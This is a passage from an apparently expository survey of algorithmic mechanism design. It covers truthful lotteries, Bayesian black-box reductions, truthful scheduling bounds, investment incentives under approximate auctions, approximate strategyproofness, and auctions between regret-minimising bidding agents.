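Randomness weakens the guarantee, however. The mechanism is "truthful in expectation", so honesty maximises a bidder's average profit, but a bidder who dislikes risk or can predict the draw might still gain by lying. The stricter "universal truthfulness" requires honesty to be best even for a bidder who knows the draw in advance. Dobzinski notes that in one variant of the multi-unit auction, fast universally truthful mechanisms can't guarantee more than half of the best welfare, while mechanisms that are truthful in expectation get arbitrarily close to all of it. Lotteries that only cancel an allocation don't help in the harder combinatorial auctions, because the 1/k limit also applies to them.

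Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy found a more general way to build lotteries from existing algorithms. They start with a relaxed problem in which the seller may fill part of an order. A computer can solve this version exactly, so VCG payments make it truthful. In the ten-unit auction, the relaxed optimum fills all of A's order and four-fifths of B's, for a welfare of 12 + 7.2 = 19.2.

A real seller can't fill four-fifths of an order, but it can halve these fractions and use them as probabilities. It fills only A's order 50% of the time, only B's 40% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. It also halves the payments. Whatever a bidder reports, its expected profit is then exactly half what it would have made in the relaxed auction, so lying can't raise its expected profit unless it would have raised its profit in the relaxed auction.

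| Bidder | Relaxed value received | Relaxed payment | Relaxed profit | Expected profit in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| B | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by two works here because, in this type of problem, the relaxed optimum is never more than twice the real one. The largest possible ratio between the two is the integrality gap. For other problems, the seller needs an approximation algorithm that provably comes within some factor β of the relaxed optimum. The seller uses it to find a lottery over real allocations that matches the relaxed solution divided by β. According to Hartline and Lucier's summary, the resulting truthful mechanism has the same approximation factor β as the algorithm.

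The construction can waste a lot of welfare. In the example, its expected welfare is 9.6, less than the greedy rule's 12. When B wins, five units are left over that C would like, but the seller can't add C's order because that would change the probabilities the proof depends on. Dobzinski and Dughmi point out that this method can never beat the integrality gap. For identical units, it can therefore guarantee at most half of the best welfare, whereas their own lotteries get arbitrarily close to all of it.

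### Using what the designer knows about the bidders

If a mechanism only has to be Bayesian truthful, and the designer knows how bidders' values are distributed, almost any algorithm can be used to build it. Hartline and Lucier proved this for bidders with one private value each. Their method is a black-box reduction, which runs the algorithm on various inputs without examining how it works. According to *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019), the practical attraction is that a designer can handle the algorithmic and economic sides of a problem separately.

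Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the middle column below shows the bidder's chance of winning at each value under the algorithm.

| Value | Original chance of winning | Chance after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |

The chance of winning falls when the bid rises from 2 to 3, so honest bidding can't be the best strategy. The repair treats bids of 2 and 3 as one interval. When the bidder bids either, the mechanism replaces the bid with a random draw from the distribution within that interval, so 2 and 3 are equally likely, and runs the algorithm on the result. Both bids now win 60% of the time, and the payment formula makes honest bidding the best strategy.

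Average welfare from this bidder rises from 1 to about 1.07 because winning chances have moved from the lower value to the higher one. The redrawn bid has the same distribution as the original, so the other bidders are unaffected on average and the mechanism can repair each bidder's chances separately.

The intervals must be chosen carefully. If a value of 1 had won 70% of the time, merging only 2 and 3 would still have left a drop from 70% to 60%, so the interval would have had to include all three values. Hartline and Lucier find suitable intervals by adapting a technique of Myerson's called ironing. The mechanism has to fix the intervals before it receives any bids.

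In practice nobody knows the exact chances of winning, so the mechanism estimates them by sampling values from the distribution and running the algorithm many times. This reduces welfare by a small amount ε. The mechanism preserves the algorithm's average performance but may lose a worst-case guarantee, since a redraw can replace a high bid with a lower one when the high bid matters.

Bidders with many private values are harder to handle. Such a bidder's list of values is its "type", and types have no natural order, so a designer can't look for places where the winning chance falls. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian replaced the intervals with a matching. Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, independently found a similar method for distributions with a small number of possible types. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application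 to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) sets out the matching step by step:

1. The bidder reports its type. The mechanism draws ℓ − 1 further types from the same distribution, which together with the report make ℓ "replicas". It also draws ℓ "surrogates".
2. For every replica and surrogate, the mechanism works out how much the replica would value what the algorithm typically gives to someone who reports the surrogate's type.
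3. It pairs replicas with surrogates so that the total of these values is as high as possible, and charges the bidder the VCG payment for its surrogate.
4. It runs the original algorithm with the surrogate's type in place of the bidder's report.

Suppose the algorithm handles one kind of request badly, so that firms asking for licences in both the north and the south usually get nothing, while firms asking only for the north usually win. A firm that wants both would be tempted to ask only for the north. Even if it asks for both, the matching tends to pair it with a surrogate that asks only for the north, which has the same effect as the misreport. Nisan and Ronen's appeals work in much the same way, except that the bidder has to find the useful misreport itself.

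Honesty is best because the matching is small enough to solve exactly, so ordinary VCG applies to it. The other bidders are unaffected because an honest bidder's type is drawn from the same distribution as the other replicas, which makes its surrogate a random draw from that distribution too. With a large ℓ, some surrogate is likely to resemble the bidder closely, which keeps the loss of welfare small.

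The second step is the weak point. Computing the average values exactly is usually intractable, so the mechanism has to estimate them from samples. The matching is then only approximately optimal, and the early reductions were only ε-truthful on average. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, removed the remaining error without computing the averages.

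Their basic tool is a lottery that selects each option with exactly the right probability, even though nobody knows what that probability is. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 30%. Before each toss, one of the two is picked at random, and the tossing stops at the first heads. That heads comes from the first coin with probability exactly two-thirds, which is its share of 60 + 30. The procedure takes a little over two tosses on average and requires no estimate of either coin's bias. In the mechanism, each toss is a single run of the algorithm on random inputs.

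For the matching, Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues use a more elaborate lottery, in which a surrogate's weight grows exponentially with its value. This lottery exactly maximises expected value plus a small bonus for randomness. The mechanism therefore loses a little welfare, but it is exactly truthful because it still optimises an objective exactly, as a maximal-in-range algorithm does.

Running time increases with the variety of bidders, because it grows polynomially with the number of sample types needed to cover every possible bidder approximately. If each bidder had ten plausible values for each of twenty separate items, that could mean 10²⁰ types. The result is therefore practical mainly when bidders' types are few or follow a simple pattern.

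The same matching can repair mechanisms that already have prices. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation* converts a mechanism in which bidders can gain up to ε on average by lying into one that is exactly Bayesian truthful. A designer with access to the distribution can thus start with a mechanism that has a small average incentive to lie and remove that incentive afterwards.

All these methods require that the designer can sample from the right distribution and that bidders' types are independent. Hartline and Lucier argue that high-volume systems such as online advertising auctions can estimate demand well enough. That seems plausible, but a bidder whose current bids affect later estimates has a reason to lie that the theorems don't account for.

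### Objectives other than welfare

The Bayesian reductions above preserve welfare, which is a sum of the bidders' values. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013), in *Understanding Incentives*, cite a negative result by Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier for objectives that are not simple sums, such as finishing a set of jobs as early as possible. No fast black-box reduction can turn every algorithm for such an objective into a truthful mechanism for the same objective without worsening the result by a factor that grows polynomially with the problem's size. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average.

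Cai and colleagues avoid the obstacle by requiring the algorithm to maximise the original objective plus a term called virtual welfare, in which some types count negatively because serving them well would tempt others to imitate them. Given an algorithm that approximates this combined objective within some factor, they construct a Bayesian truthful mechanism that achieves the same factor for the original objective. The designer must know the distribution of types, types must be independent and finite in number, and the objective must be concave, so that mixing two outcomes is never worse than the average of the two.

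One application is fairness, measured by the expected value that the worst-off bidder receives. If two bidders each value a single item at 1 and a coin toss decides who gets it, fairness is ½. For several common types of constraint, Cai and colleagues obtain a fast, truthful mechanism that maximises this measure exactly. They also show that when the goal is revenue, the combined objective is NP-hard to approximate within any polynomial factor for some natural valuations, even with a single bidder.

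### The price of truthfulness in scheduling

Limited computing power explains most of the losses so far, but requiring truthfulness can worsen the result even when computing power is unlimited. The standard example is a scheduling problem from Nisan and Ronen's 1999 paper, which founded the field. A mechanism has to assign jobs to n machines with different owners, and only a machine's owner knows how long each job would take on it. The aim is to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

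VCG minimises total processing time, which can be a poor substitute for minimising the makespan, the time when the last machine finishes. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, gives an example with ten jobs that each take 60 minutes on machine 1 and 61 minutes on any of nine others. VCG gives every job to machine 1, which needs 600 minutes, while giving each machine one job would take 61 minutes. With n machines, VCG's makespan is at most n times the shortest possible, because VCG's total processing time is at most that of the best schedule, and the best schedule's total is at most n times its makespan. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better ratio than n.

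An example with two machines shows how requiring truthfulness can delay the finish. Four jobs each take an hour on either machine, and the mechanism gives each machine two. Suppose machine 1 becomes almost instantaneous at its two jobs and slightly slower at the other two. The best schedule would move one of machine 2's jobs to machine 1, so that everything finishes in about an hour. But a truthful mechanism has to keep machine 1's assignment the same, so machine 2 still takes two hours.

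If the mechanism changed machine 1's jobs, it would take away jobs the machine had become faster at or add jobs it had become slower at. Whatever the payments, machine 1 would then gain by reporting its new times when the old ones were true, or the reverse. Mechanisms that divide the four jobs unevenly reach the same ratio of 2, some with the original times and others after similar changes to them.

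For more machines, researchers slowly raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to about √n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proves the conjecture by finding, for any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio, a case in which one machine gets all the jobs it could have shared with the other n − 1 machines, plus one of its own. The proof puts no limit on computing time, so the whole loss comes from truthfulness. If the machines' times were public, a fast algorithm could guarantee a makespan within a factor of 2 of the best.

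The conjecture left open whether randomness could help. For years the best known randomised mechanisms had ratios of roughly n/2, while the best lower bound stayed below 2, so a constant ratio seemed possible. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) gave the first lower bound that grows with n, about n/12, for a restricted class of universally truthful mechanisms. Two months later, Li's paper, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) all proved that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can have a ratio below (n + 1)/2.

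The bound comes from a case in which machine 1 has one job that only it can do, and shares one job with each of the other n − 1 machines, meaning either machine can do it. Every job takes an hour. The best schedule gives each shared job to the other machine, so everything finishes in an hour. But a shared job takes the same time on both machines, so a mechanism that treats machines alike and assigns each job separately gives it to machine 1 half the time. Machine 1's expected work is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours. The difficult part is to show that truthfulness prevents a mechanism from doing much better by taking all the jobs into account together.

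Li also constructs a mechanism that reaches this ratio exactly for seven or more machines. With ten machines, randomness improves the best possible guarantee from 10 to 5.5. All three papers are very recent, and Anastasiadis and colleagues state that AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6, helped develop and check their proof. Because three separate proofs agree, an error in the bound itself is unlikely.

The loss depends on the objective and on how much information is private. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna, 2017) proves the same limit of n for choosing a path through a network when the aim is to minimise the largest cost any owner bears. But if each machine has only one private number, its speed, monotonicity is again enough for truthfulness. Christodoulou and colleagues note that truthful mechanisms can then find the best schedule exactly,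 given unlimited computing time, and come arbitrarily close to it in polynomial time.

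## Proofs that truthful approximation can still distort investment

The mechanisms in the previous section treat each bidder's value as fixed, but bidders can often change their values by investing before an auction. For example, an airline that buys bigger planes gets more out of each landing slot. A mechanism that gives bidders no reason to lie can still encourage investments that reduce welfare.

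### Investment under exact VCG

Rogerson (1992), in *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, studied people who invest separately before they have to agree on a joint decision. He proved that, under several assumptions about who knows what, there are rules that lead all of them to invest efficiently. Under exact VCG, a single bidder's investment is profitable if and only if it raises welfare net of its cost.

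This is because a bidder's profit under VCG moves one for one with total welfare. In the ten-unit auction, A must pay 17.5 to win, which is the value B and C would lose. Suppose A can invest to raise its value from 12 to 19. If the investment costs 1, A's profit and total welfare both rise by 0.5. If it costs 2, both would fall by 0.5, so A doesn't invest.

In *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) prove that among mechanisms that always choose the best outcome, truthfulness is also necessary for efficient investment.

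### Truthful prices that mislead investors

Truthfulness no longer ensures efficient investment when the allocation is only approximate. Suppose the seller uses the greedy rule with threshold prices, which is truthful, and A's value starts at 10. The rule ranks A behind B and C and fills B's and C's orders, so welfare is 17.5. If A spends 1 to raise its value to 12, it moves to the top of the ranking, wins, and pays 10.8, for a net gain of 0.2. Welfare falls to 11 after subtracting the investment, because B and C lose goods worth 17.5 to them. A still gains because its price reflects only part of that loss.

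A designer who wants different investment incentives has to change the algorithm rather than the payment rule. Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* that all truthful mechanisms based on the same algorithm create the same incentives to invest, because a bidder's payments under any two of them can differ only by an amount that the bidder's own report doesn't affect.

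They also prove that these incentives are exactly right only if the algorithm is maximal in range or always reaches the same welfare as one that is. This is essentially Nisan and Ronen's theorem about VCG payments, but it also covers bidders whose values have an upper limit, a case Nisan and Ronen had left open. The result requires that a bidder's value for each outcome can vary independently of its other values, which excludes auctions in which every bidder values a package at the sum of its items' values.

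### From a 99% guarantee to zero

Most practical algorithms aren't maximal in range, so Akbarpour and colleagues study a weaker requirement. An algorithm's allocative guarantee is the share of the best possible welfare it achieves in the worst case when values are fixed. Its investment guarantee is the same worst-case share when one bidder can first choose an investment to maximise its own profit. For the investment guarantee, the benchmark is the welfare from the best investment followed by the best allocation, and both the achieved welfare and the benchmark are net of investment costs.

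The investment guarantee can't be higher than the allocative one, because it also covers cases where the bidder has nothing to invest in. But it can be far lower. For example, a rule could fill only one order if that order accounts for at least 99% of the combined value of all orders, and otherwise find the best allocation exactly. Its allocative guarantee is 99%, and because it is monotone, threshold prices make it truthful.

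Three new bidders now compete for ten units.

| Bidder | Value | Units wanted |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.01 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 6 |
| F | 0.5 | 5 |

The best choice is to fill D's and E's orders, which together use all ten units. D would win with any bid above zero, so it pays nothing. Suppose D can spend 200 to raise its value to 200.02. Investing increases its profit from 0.01 to 0.02, so D invests. Its order now accounts for more than 99% of the combined value, and the rule no longer fills E's order.

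| Case | Orders filled | Value | Investment cost | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D doesn't invest | D and E | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| D invests, 99% rule | D | 200.02 | 200 | 0.02 |
| D invests, best allocation | D and E | 201.02 | 200 | 1.02 |

The allocation still achieves more than 99% of the available value, but the cost of the investment cancels nearly all of it, so net welfare is 2% of what it could have been. With a smaller starting value for D and a correspondingly smaller profit from investing, this share can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the rule's investment guarantee is zero.

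D has no reason to lie at any point. After investing, it could fix the allocation by reporting its old value, because the rule would then fill E's order too. But D would still win and pay nothing, so it wouldn't gain from doing this.

In *Investment Incentives in Near-Optimal Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the same work, Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2020) prove that a monotone algorithm can have an allocative guarantee arbitrarily close to 100% and still have an investment guarantee of zero.

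### Confirming negative externalities

A's investment under the greedy rule also reduced welfare, yet the rule's investment guarantee is no worse than its allocative guarantee. A spent 1 to reach a value of 12, so welfare net of the investment was 11. If A's value had been 11 from the start, the rule would also have filled only A's order, and welfare would have been the same. The same loss can therefore occur with fixed values, so the allocative guarantee already allows for it.

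Similarly, D spending 200 to reach a value of 200.02 should be equivalent to D starting with a value of 0.02. But if D had started at 0.02, the rule would have filled E's order as well, for a welfare of 1.02. The investment didn't change whether D won, and it caused the rule to leave E's order unfilled.

Akbarpour and colleagues call this a confirming negative externality. A change in a bidder's values is confirming if the value of the outcome the bidder already gets rises by at least as much as the value of any other outcome. When bidders can only win or lose, a winner's value rises or a loser's value falls. The externality is the effect on everyone else, including the seller, so it equals the change in the other bidders' value plus the change in what this bidder pays. D's change reduced the value E received by 1 and left D's payment at zero, so the externality was −1.

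If an algorithm has no confirming negative externalities, its two guarantees are equal. To see why in the case where bidders can only win or lose, suppose the investment that maximises value minus cost gives the bidder a value of v at a cost of c.

If v − c is above the threshold price, the bidder invests and wins. It would also win a second auction in which its value was v − c from the start, so raising its value to v is a confirming change. The extra value of c exactly covers the cost of investing, and by assumption the others are no worse off in total. Net welfare is therefore at least as high as in that second auction, where the allocative guarantee applies.

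If v − c is below the threshold price, the bidder doesn't invest, and it loses. Its value without the investment is no higher than v − c. Lowering a loser's value is also a confirming change, so the same comparison works.

The benchmark is also the same as in the fixed-value auction. The investment contributes v − c if the best allocation includes the bidder, and it isn't worth making otherwise.

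An algorithm can have some confirming negative externalities and keep its guarantee, as long as none is larger than the amount by which the algorithm exceeds the guarantee on that input. But checking this requires knowing the optimum, so it is easier to verify that an algorithm has no such externalities.

### Which algorithms pass

Greedy rules pass the test, because a winner who moves up the ranking doesn't change which other orders fit. Every monotone algorithm that is "non-bossy", meaning that no bidder can change another's outcome without changing its own, also passes when bidders can only win or lose. The algorithm behind the United States broadcast incentive auction passes too, provided its software can always determine which sets of stations fit into the available spectrum.

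An algorithm can pass and still have a poor guarantee. The greedy rule, for example, has an allocative guarantee of zero, because a tiny order can block a huge one. A standard improvement chooses the better of the greedy allocation and the single most valuable order, and guarantees half of the best welfare.

This improved rule is bossy, but it still passes. Suppose three bidders want one, one and nine of ten available units and value them at 2, 1 and 8 respectively. The rule fills only the nine-unit order. If that bidder's value rises to 10, the rule also fills the first bidder's order, so the confirming change helps another bidder. Akbarpour and colleagues prove more generally that when bidders can only win or lose, an algorithm that runs several passing monotone algorithms and chooses the best result also passes.

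Some algorithms with much better allocative guarantees can still distort investment. In 2005, Briest, Krysta and Vöcking published a family of monotone algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the best welfare in polynomial time. Each algorithm rounds values down to a grid and solves the rounded problem exactly. It does this for finer and coarser grids and keeps the allocation with the highest total rounded value. If one bidder has an enormous value, a coarse grid gives the highest total, and small values round to zero on that grid.

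For example, suppose there are 1,024 bidders, and the seller can fill either the first two orders or all except the second. The first bidder's value is zero, the second's is 2 and the rest have a value of 1 each. An algorithm guaranteed to achieve just over 99% of the maximum welfare fills all except the second order, for a welfare of 1,022. The first bidder then spends 524,288 to raise its value by the same amount. The algorithm switches to rounding values down to even numbers, which turns every 1 into zero, and fills the first two orders. Welfare minus the cost of the investment is now only 2. The investor breaks even, but would profit if the investment cost slightly less.

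Akbarpour and colleagues repair the algorithm by having it compare the candidate allocations by the bidders' actual values, so in the example it would keep the 1,022 small orders. The new version also never fills an order whose rounded value is zero and breaks ties in a fixed way. Together, these two rules make the algorithm for each grid non-bossy. The allocative guarantee remains as high as before, and the investment guarantee now matches it. The repaired algorithm still runs in polynomial time, but more slowly, because it tries more grids.

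### Errors in money and errors in percentages

Hatfield and colleagues reach a seemingly more reassuring conclusion about approximate mechanisms. They show that how far a mechanism falls short of truthfulness or efficiency corresponds to how far it falls short of efficient investment. This implies that double auctions and uniform-price auctions, where every winner pays the same price per unit, lead to approximately efficient investment in large markets. *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2014) finds that workers invest almost efficiently in their skills under the matching mechanism that is best for workers, even when salaries can take only discrete values.

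These results measure errors as amounts of money, whereas the guarantees above are percentages. Suppose a truthful algorithm's welfare is always within δ of the best possible, and one bidder, who can only win or lose, has a chance to invest. This bidder's threshold price is then within δ of the VCG price, so a wrong investment decision loses at most δ. The allocation that follows can lose another δ, for a total loss of at most 2δ.

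The 99% rule has no such fixed δ. Its error can be as large as 1% of the combined value of all orders, and D's investment raised that value from 1.51 to 201.52. The resulting loss was only 1 in money, but that was about 98% of the best achievable net welfare, 1.02. Additive bounds look milder partly because they measure the loss in money rather than as a percentage, and partly because they assume that the algorithm's error stays below δ however much a bidder invests.

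An investment guarantee of zero is also a poor guide to typical auctions. These examples require an investment that is far larger than everything else at stake and barely worth its cost. If D's investment had cost 150, net welfare would have been 50.02 out of a possible 51.02, or 98%. Akbarpour and colleagues don't estimate how often bidders face investments like D's.

Knowing something about the likely cases can greatly change the guarantee. The greedy rule guarantees no share of the best welfare in general, but according to the 2020 paper, it achieves at least 98% if no order exceeds 2% of the available units, with or without investment. But an algorithm that guarantees half of the best welfare might achieve only half in every auction it runs.

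### Randomness, learning and several investors

The two guarantees aren't always equal for randomised algorithms. An algorithm that tosses a coin to decide whether to allocate optimally or sell nothing guarantees half of the best welfare on average. If the only bidder can spend 2 to raise its value from 0 to 3, it expects to get 1.5 from the investment and declines. Welfare is then 0, when investment and an optimal allocation would have given 3 minus the cost of 2, or 1. Lavi and Swamy's lotteries have the same weakness, because halving a bidder's expected profit also halves its return on an investment but not the investment's cost.

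Uncertainty on the investor's side is less harmful. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that the investment guarantee still holds when the investor doesn't know its rivals' values or its own future value, as long as it maximises its expected profit. *From Best Responses to Learning* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) drops the profit-maximising assumption. The investor there takes part in a long series of auctions and knows only its options and its past profits. It chooses among those options with a learning algorithm whose average learning regret per auction, the shortfall from the best fixed option in hindsight, becomes negligible over time.

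A small mistake by the investor can cause large losses for others. Suppose three bidders each have a value of 1, one wants 51% of the units and the other two want 50% each. The improved greedy rule fills the two smaller orders, for a welfare of 2. If the first bidder mistakenly spends 1 to raise its value to 2.01, it wins at a price of 1.02 and loses just 0.01, but net welfare falls to 1.01. This is still more than half of the best welfare, and the rule guarantees only half.

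Li and colleagues prove that total welfare is at least the guaranteed share of the benchmark minus the investor's learning regret. If the investor's choice earns δ less than another option, reducing its cost by δ would make the two equally profitable. The original guarantee would then apply, and actual welfare is only δ lower than in this hypothetical case.

The benchmark here is the best single investment for the whole series. If the benchmark instead allows a different investment for each auction, the guarantee is divided by the number of options. With ten options, even exact VCG can't guarantee more than a tenth of the best welfare, because the investor can't know in advance which option will be best for each auction.

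With several investors, exact VCG can have a bad equilibrium. Suppose a seller can fill either G's order, worth 10, or both H's and I's. H's and I's orders are worth nothing at first, but each bidder can spend 1 to raise its order's value to 9. If both invest, net welfare is 16. If only one does, G still wins and the investor loses the 1 it spent, so neither will invest if it expects the other not to. Akbarpour and colleagues can still guarantee that each bidder's choice is good given what it expects the others to do. The 2020 paper adds that with a non-bossy monotone algorithm, at least one equilibrium preserves the full allocative guarantee, though nothing ensures that bidders will reach it. Li and colleagues leave open whether learning would help several investors avoid the bad equilibria.

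## Theory and simulation of participants who optimise imperfectly

Most of the theorems so far assume that participants find and use every profitable lie. People and software often miss some, and a designer who settles for an ε-truthful mechanism may be counting on that. But participants who miss profitable lies can also fail to see that honesty is best when it is.

### When a lie isn't worth the trouble

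Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, weigh the gain from misreporting against its drawbacks, which could be the expense of finding out what rivals will report, the effort of working out a good lie, or a bad conscience. If no lie gains more than ε and the drawbacks are greater than ε, a self-interested participant reports honestly. If the drawbacks are less than ε, the theory gives no definite prediction, because the participant may have no profitable lie in the case at hand or may miss one. The bound ε also doesn't limit how far a false report is from the truth or how much it harms others.

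The gain also depends on what the participant knows. Suppose that in the ten-unit auction with the greedy rule and VCG payments, C's value is equally likely to be 8.5 or 1. If A bids honestly, A loses 5.5 when C's value is 8.5 and gains 2 when it is 1. If A bids 10, A earns nothing in either case.

| Measure of A's gain from lying | Gain |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 5.5 |
| Average, if A learns C's value before bidding | 2.75 |
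| Average, if A knows only the odds | 1.75 |

If lying costs A 2 units, A bids honestly when it knows only the probabilities of C's possible values, but lies when it learns before bidding that C's value is 8.5.

The worst-case measure assumes that participants know everyone else's reports, which Lubin and Parkes call an extreme stance. They still consider it useful because participants who discover afterwards that they would have gained by lying may consider the mechanism unfair. One compromise is to require that the possible gain from lying be negligible in, for example, 75% of cases. When they wrote, no theory connected such percentiles to what partly informed participants would do.

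### Large markets and small influence

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed "strategy-proofness in the large" as a standard for large markets. As Lubin and Parkes define it, for any ε there must be a market size beyond which no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying. The definition assumes that each participant knows only that the other reports are independent draws from the same distribution.

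Suppose a government sells bonds to thousands of banks at a uniform price, and one bank wants two lots. The bank can lower the price it pays for the first lot by underbidding on the second, but only if that second bid sets the price. This almost never happens in a large auction, so the uniform-price auction meets the standard. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails it, because the gain from underbidding remains however many other banks take part. If the lowest winning bid will be about 50, a bank that values a lot at 80 gains nearly 30 by bidding just above 50.

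Worst-case ε-truthfulness is stricter because it also covers the rare case in which the bank's second bid sets the price. If that bid is 50 and the next one down is 10, underbidding can lower the price by 40. A large market makes this case unlikely but doesn't reduce the gain.

Basu (2023), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Approximate Incentive Compatibility and Many Players*, shows that a designer can collect the entire surplus when incentive compatibility is allowed to fail by a small ε. Each participant holds a noisy private hint about a shared question, such as whether a proposed bridge would last. The mechanism pools the hints, picks the plan with the highest expected welfare and charges participants everything they can expect to gain from it, so honest participants break even on average.

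A participant could lower its payment by reporting a more pessimistic hint than the one it has, but one hint among many barely changes the estimate. Basu shows that the mechanism is ε-Bayesian truthful once the number of participants is on the order of 1/ε². This guarantee assumes that everyone else is honest. If all participants understated their hints to save a little money, the pooled estimate could be badly wrong and the bridge might not be built.

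A designer can also limit each participant's influence deliberately. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed doing this with differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. Under this standard, changing one person's report to a randomised mechanism can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^η, where η is small. A mechanism can meet the standard by drawing the outcome at random, with probabilities that rise gradually with reported welfare.

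To see what this implies for lying, let u(o) be a participant's profit from outcome o, payments included, and suppose it always lies between 0 and 1. For every outcome,

P(o | lie) ≤ e^η × P(o | honest report).

Multiplying both sides by u(o) and adding up over all outcomes gives

expected profit from lying ≤ e^η × expected profit from honesty.

The gain from lying is therefore at most e^η − 1, or about 0.051 when η is 0.05. This limit holds whatever the others report and, unlike the welfare-gap bound for VCG payments, doesn't depend on how close the mechanism comes to the best outcome. But it weakens quickly for groups, because ten people who lie together can change a probability by a factor of e^(10η), which is about 1.65 here.

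The inequality also holds with the lie and the honest report swapped, so honesty can't benefit a participant much more than any lie. Participants with little influence on the outcome therefore have little reason to report carefully, just as they have little reason to lie. A participant who would have to spend 0.1 to work out its own preferences does better to report something at random.

### What a seller can gain from ε

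Allowing a small ε can also raise revenue. Suppose a seller faces one buyer, whose value for an item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With an exactly truthful mechanism, the seller can do no better than charge 0.5, which the buyer accepts half the time, so expected revenue is 0.25. Now suppose the buyer will accept any option within ε of its best one, and picks whichever of these earns the seller the most. By setting a single price, the seller can then earn about ε/2 more.

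A menu of lotteries earns more than that. The seller offers the item in small slices of probability, with the price per unit of probability rising from 0.5 − d for the first slice to 0.5 + d for the last. A buyer whose value is in this range does best to stop at the slice whose price equals its value. But the next few slices cost only slightly more than they are worth to the buyer, so it loses only d·s² by buying an extra probability s of getting the item. A buyer that tolerates a loss of up to ε therefore tolerates an s of up to √(ε/d).

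About a fraction 2d of all possible buyers are in the range, and each pays roughly s/2 more, so the seller gains about √(εd). Spreading the prices costs the seller about d²/3, because most slices no longer sell at the best price. The net gain is largest when d is of the order of ε^(1/3), and it is then of the order of ε^(2/3). When ε is 0.001, revenue rises by roughly 3%, compared with 0.2% for a single price.

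The seller's possible gain depends on how sharply revenue falls as the price moves away from the optimum. If the lost revenue is proportional to the distance from the optimum raised to the power α, no mechanism can gain more than the order of ε^(α/(2α−1)), and some menu of lotteries achieves that order. This bound is close to ε when revenue has a sharp peak and close to √ε when the peak is nearly flat. But these gains require the buyer to choose the option that favours the seller when options are nearly tied, and ε-truthfulness gives no reason to expect that.

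### Learning agents in second-price and first-price auctions

Advertisers often tell software what a click is worth to them, and the software then bids for them in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied software that minimises regret, meaning that over time it does about as well as the best fixed bid would have. They found that users can gain by giving their software a false value in second-price auctions but generally not in first-price auctions, even though only the second-price auction is truthful.

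Their main example is an algorithm called multiplicative weights. It keeps a weight for every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, and draws each new bid at random in proportion to the weights. In simulated second-price auctions between an agent with a value of 1 and an agent with a value of 0.5, the high-value agent soon won every time. But it paid an average of about 0.27, when it would have paid 0.5 under honest bidding.

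This happens because the losing agent stops learning. Early on, the high-value agent sometimes bids below 0.5, so its rival can win, and the rival's higher bids gain weight. Once the high-value agent learns to bid above 0.5, every bid its rival is allowed to make earns zero, so the rival's weights stop changing while its bids are still spread between 0 and 0.5. Neither agent has much learning regret, since no fixed bid would have done noticeably better for either of them.

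The low price gives users a reason to lie. A user with a value of 0.4 whose rival has a value of 0.5 would never win by reporting its value honestly to its agent. If the user claims a value of 1, its agent wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 each time. The auction rule is still truthful, because no bid in a single auction can beat the honest one. The user gains because the lie changes what the rival's agent learns.

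In a first-price auction, the winner has a reason to lower its bid until it barely wins. If the high-value agent bids below its rival's value of 0.5, the rival can win at a profit and raises its bids again, which keeps the price near 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the agents' bids settle into a stable distribution, the high-value agent almost always wins and pays about the second-highest value. For the users, the first-price auction then works like a second-price auction with honest bidders, so they gain nothing by misinforming their agents.

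The proof covers "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose bids that have performed badly so far. Low learning regret alone isn't enough for its conclusion to hold. For example, two agents with values of 1 could always submit equal bids, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each would earn about 0.271 per auction on average, and no fixed bid would have earned more than about 0.27. Neither agent would have any learning regret, but the seller would receive, on average, less than half of what the item is worth to either bidder.

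The reassuring first-price result doesn't extend to auctions of several items either. In simulated first-price auctions of two advertising slots to two users with equal values, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value when users were honest with their agents, but 11% when each user chose a lie in response to the other's.

Agents that can pay one another may do even more damage. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that the second-price auction is never stable among regret-minimising agents that can make such payments. It constructs a scheme in which the player with the highest value pays the others in a way that makes bidding zero their best choice, and the seller may then receive nothing.

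### Q-learning and its settings

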